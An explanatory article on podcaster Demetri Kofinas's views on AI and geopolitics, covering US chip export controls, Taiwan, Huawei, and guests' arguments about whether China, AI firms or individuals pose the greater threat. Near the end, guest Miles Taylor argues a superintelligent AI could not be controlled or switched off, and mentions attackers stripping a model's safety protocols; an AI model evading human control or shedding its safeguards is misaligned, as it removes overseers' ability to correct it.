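# Demetri Kofinas on AI, geopolitics and US-China technology rivalry

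## Who Kofinas is and how his views can be read from interviews

Demetri Kofinas is a media entrepreneur and market analyst who hosts Hidden Forces, an interview podcast about finance, technology and political power. He founded the show in 2017, and it reached its 501st episode in October 2026. His guests are mostly economists, investors, historians, writers and former officials. With some of them he discusses artificial intelligence as a contest between states, asking whether the United States can stay ahead of China, who controls the chips, and whether governments understand what private companies are building. He asks such questions far more often than he answers them, so readers have to piece together his own position from scattered remarks, some of which carry much more weight than others.

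Four terms recur in these conversations. The AI race is the competition, between states or between companies, to build or deploy the most capable AI first. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Compute is the processing power used to train and run those models. The national security state means a government's military, intelligence and homeland-security bodies. In the Hidden Forces interview *AI and the Collapse of State Power* (2026), Kofinas asked Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the US Department of Homeland Security, how well the national security state understood what was happening inside the frontier labs.

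Kofinas came to such questions from markets and media. He studied economics and political science at New York University, with a minor in psychology, according to *Demetri Kofinas*, a profile on the site of the investment podcast Top Traders Unplugged. The fullest account of his career is *Demetri Kofinas*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET). After graduating in 2004, he worked briefly in financial services, then co-founded Guerilla Gaming Concepts, which developed software for games of skill on consoles. In 2008 he moved into designing applications for cable television. He then created and hosted an evening radio program on WNYE in New York, and later created and produced Capital Account, a finance news program broadcast in more than 100 countries. According to INET, he also worked as a consultant, devising theoretical attacks on blockchain companies' token systems to help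 the companies find weak points, and advising hedge funds and venture capital firms on investing in the same technologies. These biographies list no posts in government or AI research.

### The free hour and the paid hour

Kofinas names investors first when he addresses his audience as "investors, entrepreneurs, and everyday citizens" in the spoken opening of the Taylor episode. The Hidden Forces home page offers to help listeners "build financial security and always stay ahead of the curve." *Demetri Kofinas*, a 2026 profile on Circle, a platform for online communities, adds scholars and artists to the list. The show's conversations about war or technology are therefore often also about what to do with one's money.

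Listeners fund Kofinas's show, Hidden Forces. He told them in May 2026 that he accepts no advertisers or commercial sponsors, which at least means that no chip company or AI lab is buying airtime. Some material is behind a paywall, and the paid offerings have expanded. In August 2019 the show sold extra material, called "Overtime", and transcripts through the crowdfunding site Patreon (Hidden Forces, 2019). In 2022 he reserved the second hour of an interview with the financial historian Edward Chancellor for premium subscribers (Kofinas, 2022). By 2026 the show had three subscription tiers, and members of its "Genius community" could also join calls with guests, dinners and weekend retreats.

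The free first hour of an interview tends to cover the guest's background and diagnosis, while discussion of what ought to be done often comes in the second. The freely available record therefore contains more about dangers than remedies, which makes it harder to learn what Kofinas thinks about policy. Chancellor spent his free hour on the history and theory of interest rates, and discussed whether central banks and governments could repair the damage afterwards. At the end of Taylor's free hour, Kofinas listed the topics for the second: frameworks of governance, industrial policy, synthetic media, and the "practical policy proposals" that Taylor would like to see implemented. The division is loose, since Kofinas had already asked Taylor about arms control (agreements between rival states to limit a dangerous technology) before the break.

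The record is also somewhat unreliable. Metacast, a podcast app, generates its transcripts with AI and warns that they may contain errors. Its transcript of the Taylor episode renders the host's name as "Dimitri Cafinas" and Anthropic's Claude Mythos model as "clawed mythos". Taylor's central claim, that AI threatens the human species, becomes "a threat to the speech." Some sentences are missing their endings, and in places a question and its answer run together in one paragraph, so the reader has to infer who is speaking from context. Long, coherent passages are still fairly reliable, but a single striking phrase may be a transcription error.

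### Which remarks count for most

Kofinas's monologues reveal the most about his own views, followed by his spoken asides, how he frames questions, the episode summaries and, lastly, his choice of guests.

Kofinas's monologues are the best evidence of his views because he writes them himself and has no guest to draw out or be polite to. His appearances on other people's programs are nearly as good, since he is the one answering questions. He republished one of them, a conversation with the financial commentator Grant Williams, as Hidden Forces' *Navigating the Fourth Turning* (2025). According to its summary, he stressed how media shape collective narratives and widen divisions in society. Another appearance, Top Traders Unplugged's *Financial Nihilism*, has segments on the collapse of the social contract and on whether technology unites or divides. The summary and the segment list are both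 about social order and give little evidence of his views on chips or China.

Kofinas's asides during interviews are less considered, but they still express his own views. For instance, he was describing his own work when he told Taylor that Anthropic's Claude was a better senior producer than anyone he had ever tried to hire, and that he was using only a fraction of what such systems could do. His expressions of agreement are less reliable evidence of his views. When Taylor argued that society had not begun to discuss how democracy would adapt to very powerful individuals, Kofinas replied that he "couldn't agree more". He may well have meant it, but hosts also say such things to keep a guest talking. An aside in which he disagrees, or raises an argument the guest has not made, is better evidence.

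Kofinas's questions show what he thinks is worth asking. They may also contain a premise, as when he asked Taylor whether there was "a fundamental misunderstanding" between Silicon Valley and the national security state, but he left Taylor to confirm or deny it. In an endorsement on the show's home page, the author Luke Burgis praises Kofinas because "he always challenges", and an interviewer with that reputation will raise objections he does not hold.

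The written summaries are harder to attribute. They are unsigned and in the third person, yet Kofinas seems to have a hand in them. The Hidden Forces summary of a January 2026 interview with the philosopher Rebecca Goldstein opens with "Demetri Kofinas speaks with" and switches to "Rebecca and I" a sentence later. His spoken introduction to the Taylor episode follows the written summary almost word for word. But a summary mostly sets out the guest's case, and its claims are not always attributed. In the Taylor summary, the threat to civilization is one that "Miles believes AI poses", while "the epistemic collapse already underway", meaning the loss of any shared way of telling what is true, is presented as fact. Kofinas can be credited with that second claim because in the recording he speaks, in his own voice, of a collapse "that we are already living through". Where only the written summary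 is available, a claim should be attributed to the summary rather than to him.

The guest list is the weakest guide to Kofinas's views. Taylor reached the show through the technology investor John Borthwick, and Kofinas joked on air that he was about the third guest in a row to come that way. Kofinas could hardly agree with both Eric Schmidt, who ran Google for a decade, and Shoshana Zuboff, who uses Google as the leading example in her critique of "surveillance capitalism," yet the home page highlights include both.

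### The 2017 monologue

The best single piece of evidence for Kofinas's views is a monologue he recorded on December 15, 2017, and released as Episode 28, "Industrial Society and Its Future: Machine Intelligence, Encryption, and the Will to Power". Nothing else in the Hidden Forces archive centers on his own thinking about machines. In May 2026 he described it as "I think my only monologue ever", but it may not be, because the late-2018 episodes include an "American Zeitgeist" commentary on politics and culture with no guest in its title.

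The first half of the title comes from "Industrial Society and Its Future", the manifesto that Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, got newspapers to print in 1995. Kaczynski was a mathematics professor at Berkeley who became a hermit and then a terrorist. His bombs killed three people, and he evaded the FBI for almost 18 years until his brother turned him in, according to BackStory's *The Terror of Technology*. The manifesto's central psychological idea is that people need what Kaczynski called the power process, which means having a goal, working towards it, attaining it at least some of the time, and having autonomy in how they pursue it. He argued that industrial society meets bodily needs with little effort and takes important decisions out of the individual's control, which leaves people both comfortable and miserable. The other half of the title borrows "the will to power" from Friedrich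 Nietzsche, who used it for a basic drive to assert and extend one's strength.

According to the episode's summary, Kofinas (2017), in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, read passages from Kaczynski's manifesto alongside passages from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In the essay, Joy warns that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could escape human control. He quotes Kaczynski at length on the prospect that people will drift into such dependence on machines that they have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. Joy abhorred the bombings but thought the argument needed an answer. Kofinas's reading from the manifesto is likewise no sign that he shares Kaczynski's remedy, the destruction of the industrial system, and nothing in his summaries suggests that he does.

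He set clips of Barack Obama, Apple's Tim Cook and the banker Jamie Dimon around the readings to bring in power, privacy and control. Kofinas recalled in 2026 that one of his examples was the San Bernardino case, in which the FBI could not get into a terrorist's locked iPhone and Washington argued over whether to make technology companies build a way in for the government. He also half-remembered a clip of Obama likening a phone to "a Swiss bank in everybody's pocket." The case is a practical version of the power process, because a person whose device nobody else can open has a space that no institution controls. A key would let the state see into everyone's life, but without one it loses some of its ability to protect people from one another.

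The line of argument is fairly clear from these materials. Digital technology and machine intelligence carry out human purposes, but they also change how people experience the world, how able they feel to act in it, and what they think a human being is. Whoever controls the technology therefore has power over people, which makes it urgent to ask what the technology is for. Kofinas asked "What is the goal of the machine?" and what we seek to accomplish with our technologies, and he also asked about costs and benefits. The summary leaves these questions open, and only subscribers can read the transcript.

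The summary does not mention China, chips or any race between states. It describes a contest between individuals and the large public and private systems they live in. The monologue is strong evidence of what worries Kofinas about intelligent machines, but offers almost none about what he thinks the US should do about China.

Kofinas replayed the 2017 monologue on August 29, 2022, as Episode 268, *Machine Intelligence, Humanity, & the Will to Power*. The new title replaced "Encryption" with "Humanity" and dropped Kaczynski's title. The accompanying note is in the third person but describes Kofinas's own beliefs, so it deserves more trust than most summaries. He had returned to the recording while preparing to interview Alex Lee Moyer, who directed a documentary about the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones. According to the note, he believed when he started the show, "and still does", that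 advances in technology and science were driving many of the social and political changes of the time. The note describes the monologue as more relevant in 2022 than in 2017 and includes the line "nothing short of our humanity is at stake." The dangers it lists are total war, "the creeping security state and surveillance capitalism", and spreading apathy and nihilism. It also describes listeners' own engagement as decisive, which is much more hopeful than anything in Kaczynski.

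### From philosophy towards great-power politics

The show had been moving toward subjects like total war. According to that note, many of the early episodes dealt with "epistemology, identity, and meaning", and Episode 11 was about the incompleteness of formal systems in mathematics. In 2018 Hidden Forces promoted *Hello World*, a book that urges people to question algorithms as they would any other source of power. That November it released an episode on the US-China trade war, followed a week later by one on why philosophy is not going away. Topics on the August 2019 program included a "tech cold war" with China. In August 2022, hours after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, landed in Taiwan, Kofinas hosted a public call on whether the United States was ready to defend the island, and he replayed the monologue later that month. He then interviewed the historian Chris Miller about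 semiconductors and US-China competition in Episode 274.

By 2026 geopolitics had become the largest part of the program. Of the thirty episodes that Hidden Forces released between mid-December 2025 and June 1, 2026, fourteen were mainly about war or rivalry between states, including eight about the war with Iran. Six had AI in the title or as their main subject. The program also continued to cover its older concerns. An episode with the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn treated AI as a risk to "not only our lives but also our humanity", and the writer Paul Kingsnorth appeared in the episode *Against the Machine*, recorded in September 2025.

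Kofinas does not present himself as an authority on AI. Introducing Taylor in May 2026, he said the show had covered the subject "here and there" and that he was now "making a conscious effort to build a deeper knowledge base". His concern about the security agencies had also changed. In 2022 he counted the security state among the threats to people's humanity, but four years later he was asking whether it knew enough about the labs to do its job. Near the end of the free hour, Taylor's account of the encryption fight reminded him of the old monologue. In 2017, Kofinas said, "we had the luxury of time, or at least we perceived that we did", and could hold "philosophical Jeffersonian debates about privacy versus security." He said that world was "so far gone" and that people were now more or less at the mercy of events.

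## Chips, Taiwan and export controls

From 2022 to 2025, Kofinas released four interviews that covered AI chips and Washington's attempt to keep the best ones out of China. AI chips are processors built for the large parallel calculations used to train and run AI models. Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods to foreign buyers or require a license for it. Since October 2022, American controls have, at least on paper, barred China from buying advanced AI chips and much of the machinery for making them.

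### How a chip reaches a buyer

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, designs its chips in the United States and sends the designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. The leading foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. It prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. The most advanced of these machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to draw very fine lines. Other steps need machines from the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, or from Japan's Tokyo Electron. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data fast enough to keep it working. The finished chip then goes to a data center.

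American chipmaking machines give Washington power over chips made abroad. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 podcast debate from the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank's senior fellow Chris McGuire explained that no one can make an advanced chip without American technology, so US regulators can claim authority over the chip even if a foreign company designed it and a foreign factory made it. The first Trump administration used this authority in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the Biden administration extended its use to China as a whole. McGuire worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden, so he was defending a policy he had helped to run.

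Washington can intervene at each of these steps, but some restricted technology still gets through at each one. China cannot buy EUV machines, but McGuire told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, that Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell some older lithography machines to all but a handful of Chinese factories. A Chinese company can also use a front company in Malaysia or Singapore, which sends the chip design to TSMC under its own name. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, McGuire said that TSMC made many of the processors in Huawei's best AI chip and that they reached China illegally. A US rule requires foundries to check for such designs, but the Trump administration was not enforcing it in June 2026.

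Smugglers also move finished chips through third countries. Chinese labs can legally rent chips, too. In the debate, McGuire told his opponent, the writer Sebastian Mallaby, that DeepSeek could have trained its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's computers. DeepSeek is the Chinese lab whose capable and reportedly cheap model drew worldwide attention in early 2025. McGuire saw one advantage in renting, which is that an American company can cut off a customer. Mallaby pointed out that the company first has to know which customers are Chinese. A lab can also put questions to an American model and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation, which doesn't require any chips to cross a border.

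### Why Taiwan matters

According to *GeoTech Wars*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States make the most advanced chips. American companies have most of their AI chips made in Taiwan. This concentration let Washington cripple Huawei's AI business by pressuring one Taiwanese supplier, but it also means that a Chinese blockade of the island would cut American labs off from most of their new chips. China would suffer too. McGuire noted on ChinaTalk that every large Chinese technology company still relies on TSMC, and that many BYD electric cars use TSMC chips for driver assistance.

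Kofinas was interested in Taiwan before his interviews about AI chips. In an earlier two-hour conversation on Hidden Forces, he and the analyst Ian Easton discussed the island's history, its commercial and strategic importance, and what an invasion would mean for the United States and its allies. On his public call of August 2022, released as Hidden Forces' *How to Prepare for the Next Taiwan Strait Crisis* (2022), Dmitri Alperovitch, Elbridge Colby and Jamil Jaffer discussed how the US could prepare for a Chinese blockade or invasion. According to the fuller summary from Hidden Forces, they also considered the possibility that the US would lose such a war within a few years. Kofinas is not known to have said publicly whether the US should fight for the island.

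### Four interviews, 2022 to 2025

Kofinas recorded his first interview about chips, Hidden Forces Episode 274, *The Battle Over Semiconductors & US-China Competition* (2022), on September 27 and released it on October 3, days before the Biden administration announced its export controls. His guest was Chris Miller, a historian at Tufts University and the author of *Chip War*. The free hour mostly covered how the industry works, including the production steps, the incentives and the role of subsidies. It also covered why such an efficient and widely spread supply chain was, in the summary's words, "more vulnerable than ever to geopolitical disruption." The paid hour was about strategy, including attempts to make supply more resilient and the obstacles facing the United States and China.

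By March 2024, when Kofinas recorded Episode 356, Washington had issued a second round of export controls. His guest was Paul Triolo, who led China and technology policy at the advisory firm Albright Stonebridge Group. Triolo's article for *American Affairs* on how Beijing and the Chinese chip industry were responding to the controls inspired the episode. According to the summary from Hidden Forces, the two men asked what the Biden administration's goals were, whether the administration itself knew, and whether the goals were clear to Western companies that earned much of their revenue in China. These questions are the closest thing to pushback in the written summaries of the chip interviews, which otherwise list topics. But the summary attributes them to both men, and Kofinas could doubt that the policy had a clear aim without opposing it.

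Miller returned after the 2024 election for Episode 388 of Hidden Forces, *Semiconductors, Tariffs, & Chip Restrictions Under Trump*. He and Kofinas discussed government spending under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. They also discussed the difficulties at Intel and at TSMC's Arizona plant, the two most obvious ways for the US to become less dependent on Taiwan. They then considered how effective the export controls had been and how to improve them. The episode summary refers to loopholes that Chinese companies "are systematically exploiting". It also describes the possibility that those companies could leapfrog American ones in the race toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, as a national security threat. It's unclear whether Miller, Kofinas or both raised that concern.

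Miller's clearest claim, in the CSIS episode, is that no country, including the US, can be fully independent in chips. If he is right, new American factories won't end the dependence on Taiwan, and China will struggle to do without other countries. His public statements here don't place him between the supporters and critics of the controls, although he may seem to belong there.

The last of the four, Episode 448, was Hidden Forces' *Investing on the Front Lines of the AI Arms Race* (2025), with the investor Nathan Benaich, who publishes the annual *State of AI Report*. Kofinas and Benaich discussed DeepSeek in the free hour. In the paid hour, they discussed China's strategy of leading in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and how export controls, energy shortages and red tape might affect the race. They also discussed whether AI was a bubble and where in the industry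 profits would end up.

### The case for a compute lead

McGuire argues that what counts is a country's total compute, which is the number of chips multiplied by how good each one is. China can partly make up for weak chips by linking more of them together. McGuire's team in government assumed that it could do this without any loss, but China still has to make the chips.

On ChinaTalk, McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans. Nvidia's new chip in late 2027 would have 26 times the performance of the one Huawei planned for the same year. If Nvidia made seven to eight million chips that year, Huawei would need about 200 million to match their combined performance. Even with what McGuire considered a generous estimate of the share that would work, making that many would take 11 million wafers, while TSMC's entire annual output is 17 million. Bloomberg was reporting at the time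 that Huawei would make 600,000 chips in 2026. Huawei was also using up a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory that it could no longer legally replace.

These forecasts rest on corporate roadmaps, and McGuire simplified further by treating every chip as its maker's best. In the 2026 debate he forecast a 17-fold gap in quality, well below 26-fold. Even if he were wrong by a factor of three, Huawei would still be far behind.

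Huawei's history is stronger evidence than any roadmap. In 2019 it designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it. Then the US cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei's engineers could still design chips, but according to McGuire the company made no AI chips until 2024, when it produced a substantially worse one.

McGuire wants the American lead to be as large as possible because he expects AI to matter throughout the economy and in war. His military examples are logistics, hacking enemy networks, and drone swarms, which would need a lot of compute in combat. He also argues that a country well ahead of its rivals has time to write careful rules for its own labs.

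### Beijing's answer

The case against the controls is that they gave China a reason to develop its own chip technology. Chinese companies had been buying from TSMC and Nvidia because no domestic supplier was as good. Once Washington could cut off that supply, those companies needed a Chinese alternative, and Beijing had a strong reason to fund one. The Hidden Forces summary of the Triolo interview describes a new top-down industrial policy and full support for open-source hardware architectures, chip blueprints that Washington would find hard to withhold because no single company owns them. It also warns of long-term harm to major Western chip companies, which could lose Chinese customers permanently. Kofinas and Triolo ended by discussing whether China's success in electric cars was a sign of what could happen in other industries.

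McGuire accepts much of this. He says Beijing responded in 2022 by deciding to make everything at home, and he agrees that it has done so very well in other industries. But he argues that chips are harder because EUV machines are among the most complicated ever built. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, adds that Western carmakers weren't paying attention to electric cars, whereas Huawei has to catch up with Nvidia and TSMC while they are investing heavily in the same field.

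Neither reply fully resolves the worry. Mallaby, who visited Huawei in 2026, described a phone that takes mediocre photographs, which are corrected in the cloud an hour later because the phone's own chips aren't good enough. People want the phone anyway. McGuire answered, correctly, that phone chips are smaller and much easier to make than AI chips, but less advanced chips may be good enough for some uses of AI too. CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire* discusses reports of a Chinese EUV prototype. A prototype is a long way from a machine that can run in a factory every day, though it would be a start on the hardest part.

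McGuire and Triolo could both be right, since the controls may hold down Chinese output for years and still leave China with a complete chip industry. They disagree mainly about timing. McGuire is betting that the American lead will grow faster than China can replace its foreign suppliers. Triolo's account gives more reason to worry about the 2030s, when China's supply chain may no longer include any American machines that Washington could use as leverage.

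It may also be too late to restore China's dependence on American chips. When the US offered in 2025 to resume sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, Beijing said it didn't want them. McGuire suspected this was a bargaining tactic. He thought China could reserve enough of its market to sell every domestic chip and buy American chips as well. If so, lifting the controls would give Chinese labs more compute without restoring that dependence.

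China has also learned to retaliate. Its 2025 restrictions on rare-earth magnets, mainly a response to tariffs, led American carmakers to warn that they would soon have to shut down. Schneider thought fear of a repeat was keeping the Trump administration from imposing new chip controls.

### The controls in 2026

McGuire estimated in the Council on Foreign Relations debate that Huawei would produce about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, on the assumptions most generous to Huawei. He is an advocate, but Huawei's reported 600,000 chips would come to even less, about 2 percent, because that is roughly a tenth of Nvidia's number and each chip is about a fifth as good. The controls on chipmaking machines and memory seem to be working.

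The controls on finished chips have done much worse, largely because of Washington. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. In December it agreed to let China buy the much more powerful H200, with the US government taking a 25 percent cut. When he debated Mallaby, McGuire didn't think any had arrived. In November 2026 a House committee said that over six months Washington had approved the sale of almost 900,000 AI chips to Chinese buyers, according to a Reuters headline listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. Those chips may not all have been delivered, but the number is one and a half times Huawei's expected output for the whole year, and any H200s among them are better than anything Huawei makes.

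A bureaucratic mistake gave Chinese companies another way to get chips. In 2023 the US extended its ban to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, so that Tencent, for example, couldn't order chips through a Malaysian subsidiary. Shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration introduced a rule requiring a license for AI chip exports to every country, and it deleted the clause on overseas subsidiaries as redundant. The Trump administration then said it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, and as of June 2026 it had not issued a replacement. Read literally, the regulations now let a Chinese subsidiary abroad buy Nvidia's best chips or have its own made at TSMC.

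That June, McGuire told Schneider that some companies had decided to read the rules literally. The Commerce Department had closed the loophole about two weeks earlier with emergency guidance issued on a Sunday. The government has no record of sales that don't need a license, so officials may never know how many chips were sold this way.

Chip smuggling has become harder to dispute. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on December 3, 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (PBS News, December 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). The admission went against his company's interest, since Huang wants to sell to China and had described it in 2025 as "nanoseconds behind" the US in chipmaking. He also said Nvidia had complied with the export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no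 evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Newsweek, December 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Enforcement has been slow. US agencies began investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, in 2024, and the administration blacklisted it in November 2026, according to headlines on the same Council on Foreign Relations page.

### What a three-month gap can show

Even so, Chinese models are close behind American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Mallaby had already argued that a gap of three to six months hardly matters, because how quickly a country puts AI to use may matter more. McGuire conceded that deployment matters but thought no advantage there could make up for a lead of 18 to 24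 months.

A small gap doesn't by itself show that the controls failed, because the gap might be even smaller if Chinese labs could buy all the chips they could afford. Nobody can observe what the gap would be in that case, but Chinese AI companies say they are short of compute, and McGuire is sure that without the controls China would have built some of the largest data centers in the world.

Benchmarks also measure how good a model is, but not how many people can use it. A lab can put its scarce chips into one training run, distill American models, and still lack the compute to serve hundreds of millions of customers. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that labs keep to themselves, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in spring 2026.

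Still, supporters of the controls can't explain away every Chinese success as a leak, because McGuire's theory can be tested. If he is right, the shortage should hurt more each year as training runs grow, and by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough compute at home to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. A gap of only three months at the end of 2026 counts somewhat against him. But he assumed the US wouldn't sell China many chips, and it has since approved the sale of a great many. If Chinese labs keep up through 2028 with the help of American chips, that won't show much about how they would do without them.

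As far as is known, Kofinas has not said publicly whether the controls work or are wise. In the May 2026 episode of Hidden Forces, he cited McGuire to Miles Taylor as someone who puts American technological dominance ahead of arms control, but he offered this as one of two views for Taylor to choose between and endorsed neither. In 2024, he and Triolo asked whether Washington knows what it wants. That question has become harder to answer now that the same government bans some AI chips and takes a share of the revenue from others. He hasn't returned to it lately. None of the nine episodes from October 5, 2026 through Hidden Forces' *Why We Ask Why*, released on November 23, lists chip controls or Taiwan among its subjects, although the one with the technology investor Paul Kedrosky lists a "US-China technological arms race" among the things that make the AI investment boom dangerous.

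## Whether China, AI companies or individuals are the greater threat

Export controls make most sense if the main danger from AI is a rival state having more of it, which is roughly how some of Kofinas's guests see it. Others worry more about lone attackers, or about a government and its own AI companies fighting over who decides how the technology is used. Kofinas laid out most of his reasoning about lone attackers in the free hour of his conversation with Miles Taylor. His conversations about war with China and about AI companies were mostly in paid second hours.

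### China, rising or declining

In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Kofinas interviewed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at MIT. The two had just written a book on AI with Henry Kissinger. According to Hidden Forces' *The Age of A.I. and Our Human Future* (2021), they spent an hour on how AI works, then discussed national security and what happens to people's sense of meaning when machines give answers they can't explain. The summary doesn't mention China, although Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and had discussed how the US could win the technology contest with China that March, in the Hoover Institution's *Eric Schmidt Talks About The Great Sino-US Tech War* (2021). The only question the Hidden Forces summary attributes to Kofinas alone was about blockchains.

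In a 2025 interview summarized in Hidden Forces' *God Mode*, Bruno Maçães, a former Portuguese minister for European affairs, argues that great powers now compete to build the world that everyone else lives in, and no longer just for territory and resources. The winners get "back-doors into all aspects of our lives" and can change things whenever they choose. A country could lose this contest without any fighting, by coming to depend on systems that another country controls. Kofinas and Maçães asked why the US had stopped building the global order it once championed, which gave China an opening to build one on its own technical standards and ideology. Maçães returned in March 2026, days after the war with Iran began. According to Hidden Forces, they discussed whether Washington was giving up soft power for military force, and why Beijing might be the most important audience for the war.

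Just before that war started, Kofinas interviewed Odd Arne Westad about a much larger one. Westad, a Yale historian, thinks the years before 1914 are a better guide to the present than the Cold War is. Hidden Forces' *The Coming Storm* describes parallels between Germany's rise then and China's now. Westad says that in both cases the established powers failed to bring the newcomer into international arrangements it had reason to respect. The paid hour covered the places where a war could start: Taiwan, the Korean Peninsula, the South China Sea, and China's border with India. It also covered the domestic politics that left leaders in 1914 with few ways to back down, and the possibility that terrorists could set off a war between great powers.

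The summary doesn't mention AI, so it doesn't show how dangerous Westad thinks Chinese AI is. His comparison is relevant here mainly because of the terrorists. In June 1914 a nineteen-year-old shot the heir to the Austrian throne, and within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. The assassin had a pistol but no army, and he was dangerous because of how states reacted. This makes it hard to treat violent individuals and rival states as separate threats.

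Logan Wright, who leads research on Chinese markets at the Rhodium Group, disputes the premise that China is rising. Kofinas interviewed him in September 2026 for Episode 500. Hidden Forces' *Why the China Threat Is Overblown* sets out his argument that China's growth depended on the largest credit expansion in any single country in over a century, and that the financial system can no longer produce growth that way. In Wright's view, official GDP figures hide how badly households, local governments and the property market are doing, and Beijing can't engineer a recovery because it can't generate enough demand at home. In the paid hour, he and Kofinas compared China with Japan in the 1990s and with the Soviet Union under Brezhnev, and discussed what American strategy should look like if China is declining.

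Wright's conclusion is milder than the episode's title. He thinks the US and its allies can deter the threats China poses, but only if they act together. His Soviet comparison is also a reason not to be complacent, because the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity with the US and invaded Afghanistan while its economy stagnated under Brezhnev. Decline can even make a government more reckless. In 1914 some German generals wanted war soon because they expected Russia to be too strong in a few years. Whatever is wrong with China's banks, its best AI models are still close behind the American ones, and a state with a weak economy can still pay for a few very good labs.

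Westad worries about shutting out a rising power and Wright about overestimating a declining one, so they would give a president rather different advice. Kofinas interviewed them seven months apart and is not known to have said publicly which of them he believes.

### Taylor's case against individuals

Taylor began worrying about AI around 2008, near the end of his time in the Bush administration, when he attended a briefing on enemies who might use technology to design pathogens. He told Kofinas in the Hidden Forces interview that he then spent almost a decade getting the Department of Homeland Security reorganized around the danger. This involved dozens of offices and billions of dollars, and he still doubts it was close to enough. Kofinas brought up the hantavirus outbreak then in the news, which had begun on a cruise ship. Health officials had sounded confident at first and then had to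 backtrack, which suggested to Kofinas that "we're not prepared on an institutional level".

Kofinas then asked Taylor to compare AI with the September 11 attacks, which had drawn Taylor into government. Taylor called AI an order of magnitude more significant because it threatens the species rather than one nation. He considers himself a techno-optimist, but he expects AI to surpass human intelligence and thinks people who promise to keep it under control are the ones exaggerating. He compared trying to contain it to trying to keep water from flowing through rocks.

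His evidence for this was weak. He cited a recent leak of source code for Anthropic's Claude, which he said attackers could build on and perhaps strip of its safety protocols. But an attacker needs a model's trained parameters to remove its safety training, and a leak of a product's source code doesn't provide those. Open-weight models would have been a better example. Kofinas did not challenge the claim about the species and moved on to what governments understand.

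Taylor then discussed what he calls asymmetric capabilities, which let a small group do what once took a state. Al-Qaeda needed nineteen hijackers to turn airliners into missiles. Russia's Internet Research Agency had about 500 people working on the 2016 American election, and Taylor said he could now run a very similar operation alone, on perhaps a thousandth of the budget. His example from hacking was Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that finds software vulnerabilities. He thought Anthropic had somewhat overstated the model's abilities, but that even a marginal improvement made it dangerous. He also claimed that almost anyone could, with time and a little money, develop state-like capabilities in almost every domain.

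That last claim goes too far. One person with a homemade drone has something that only armies used to have, but an army has thousands of them, along with people to repair and replace them. Producing as much propaganda as 500 Russians also doesn't necessarily change how people vote. Kofinas raised a different objection, asking whether this was just the normal progression of technology, which always makes it possible to do more with less. Taylor, who said any individual "can be a god or a devil," agreed that it had been foreseeable. But he thought it was new for individuals to have so much power across so many fields at once, in a democracy that still relies on central services and central police.

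Kofinas listed cyberattacks on infrastructure, biological weapons, autonomous weapons, synthetic media, and AI as a multiplier of great-power competition, and asked Taylor to rank them by how soon they might arrive, how bad they would be, and how prepared the country was. He then suggested an answer by asking whether bioweapons came first, and Taylor agreed that they were "number one, far and away."

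Taylor judged threats by whether they had a "kill switch". If someone hijacked every self-driving Tesla, the company could shut the cars down. In a mass cyberattack, someone could probably turn off the network or, in the extreme case, the internet. But nobody can turn off a pathogen. A vaccine or treatment takes months or years to develop, and immunity can't be distributed online. Taylor thought AI might also speed up diagnosis and treatment, but he expected attackers to keep the advantage for a long time. He wanted towns to be able to identify and contain a new pathogen without waiting for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and he thought there were still several years to prepare.

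Whether a threat has a kill switch is a good test of how long a disaster would last, but it doesn't measure how likely the disaster is, and Kofinas had also asked about timing and severity. Using a kill switch can also be a disaster, since turning off the internet would cut off hospitals and banks. Taylor opened by arguing that nobody can control an AI more intelligent than people. If so, that AI has no kill switch either, and by his own standard it should rank at least as high as a pathogen.

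### Kofinas on the power of the state

Kofinas gave more of his own views in this part of the conversation than almost anywhere else in his interviews about AI. He said that industrialization set labor against capital and crowded people into cities, and governments responded by creating new regulatory bodies. The internet brought mass surveillance. In every case he knew of, the government's powers grew because the public wanted regulation or, after September 11, safety. With AI, he said, "it feels like the opposite might be true." He couldn't see how a centralized bureaucracy would manage a technology that moves faster than regulators and may be able to improve itself. He thought AI might undermine both the social contract and the government's ability to mediate.

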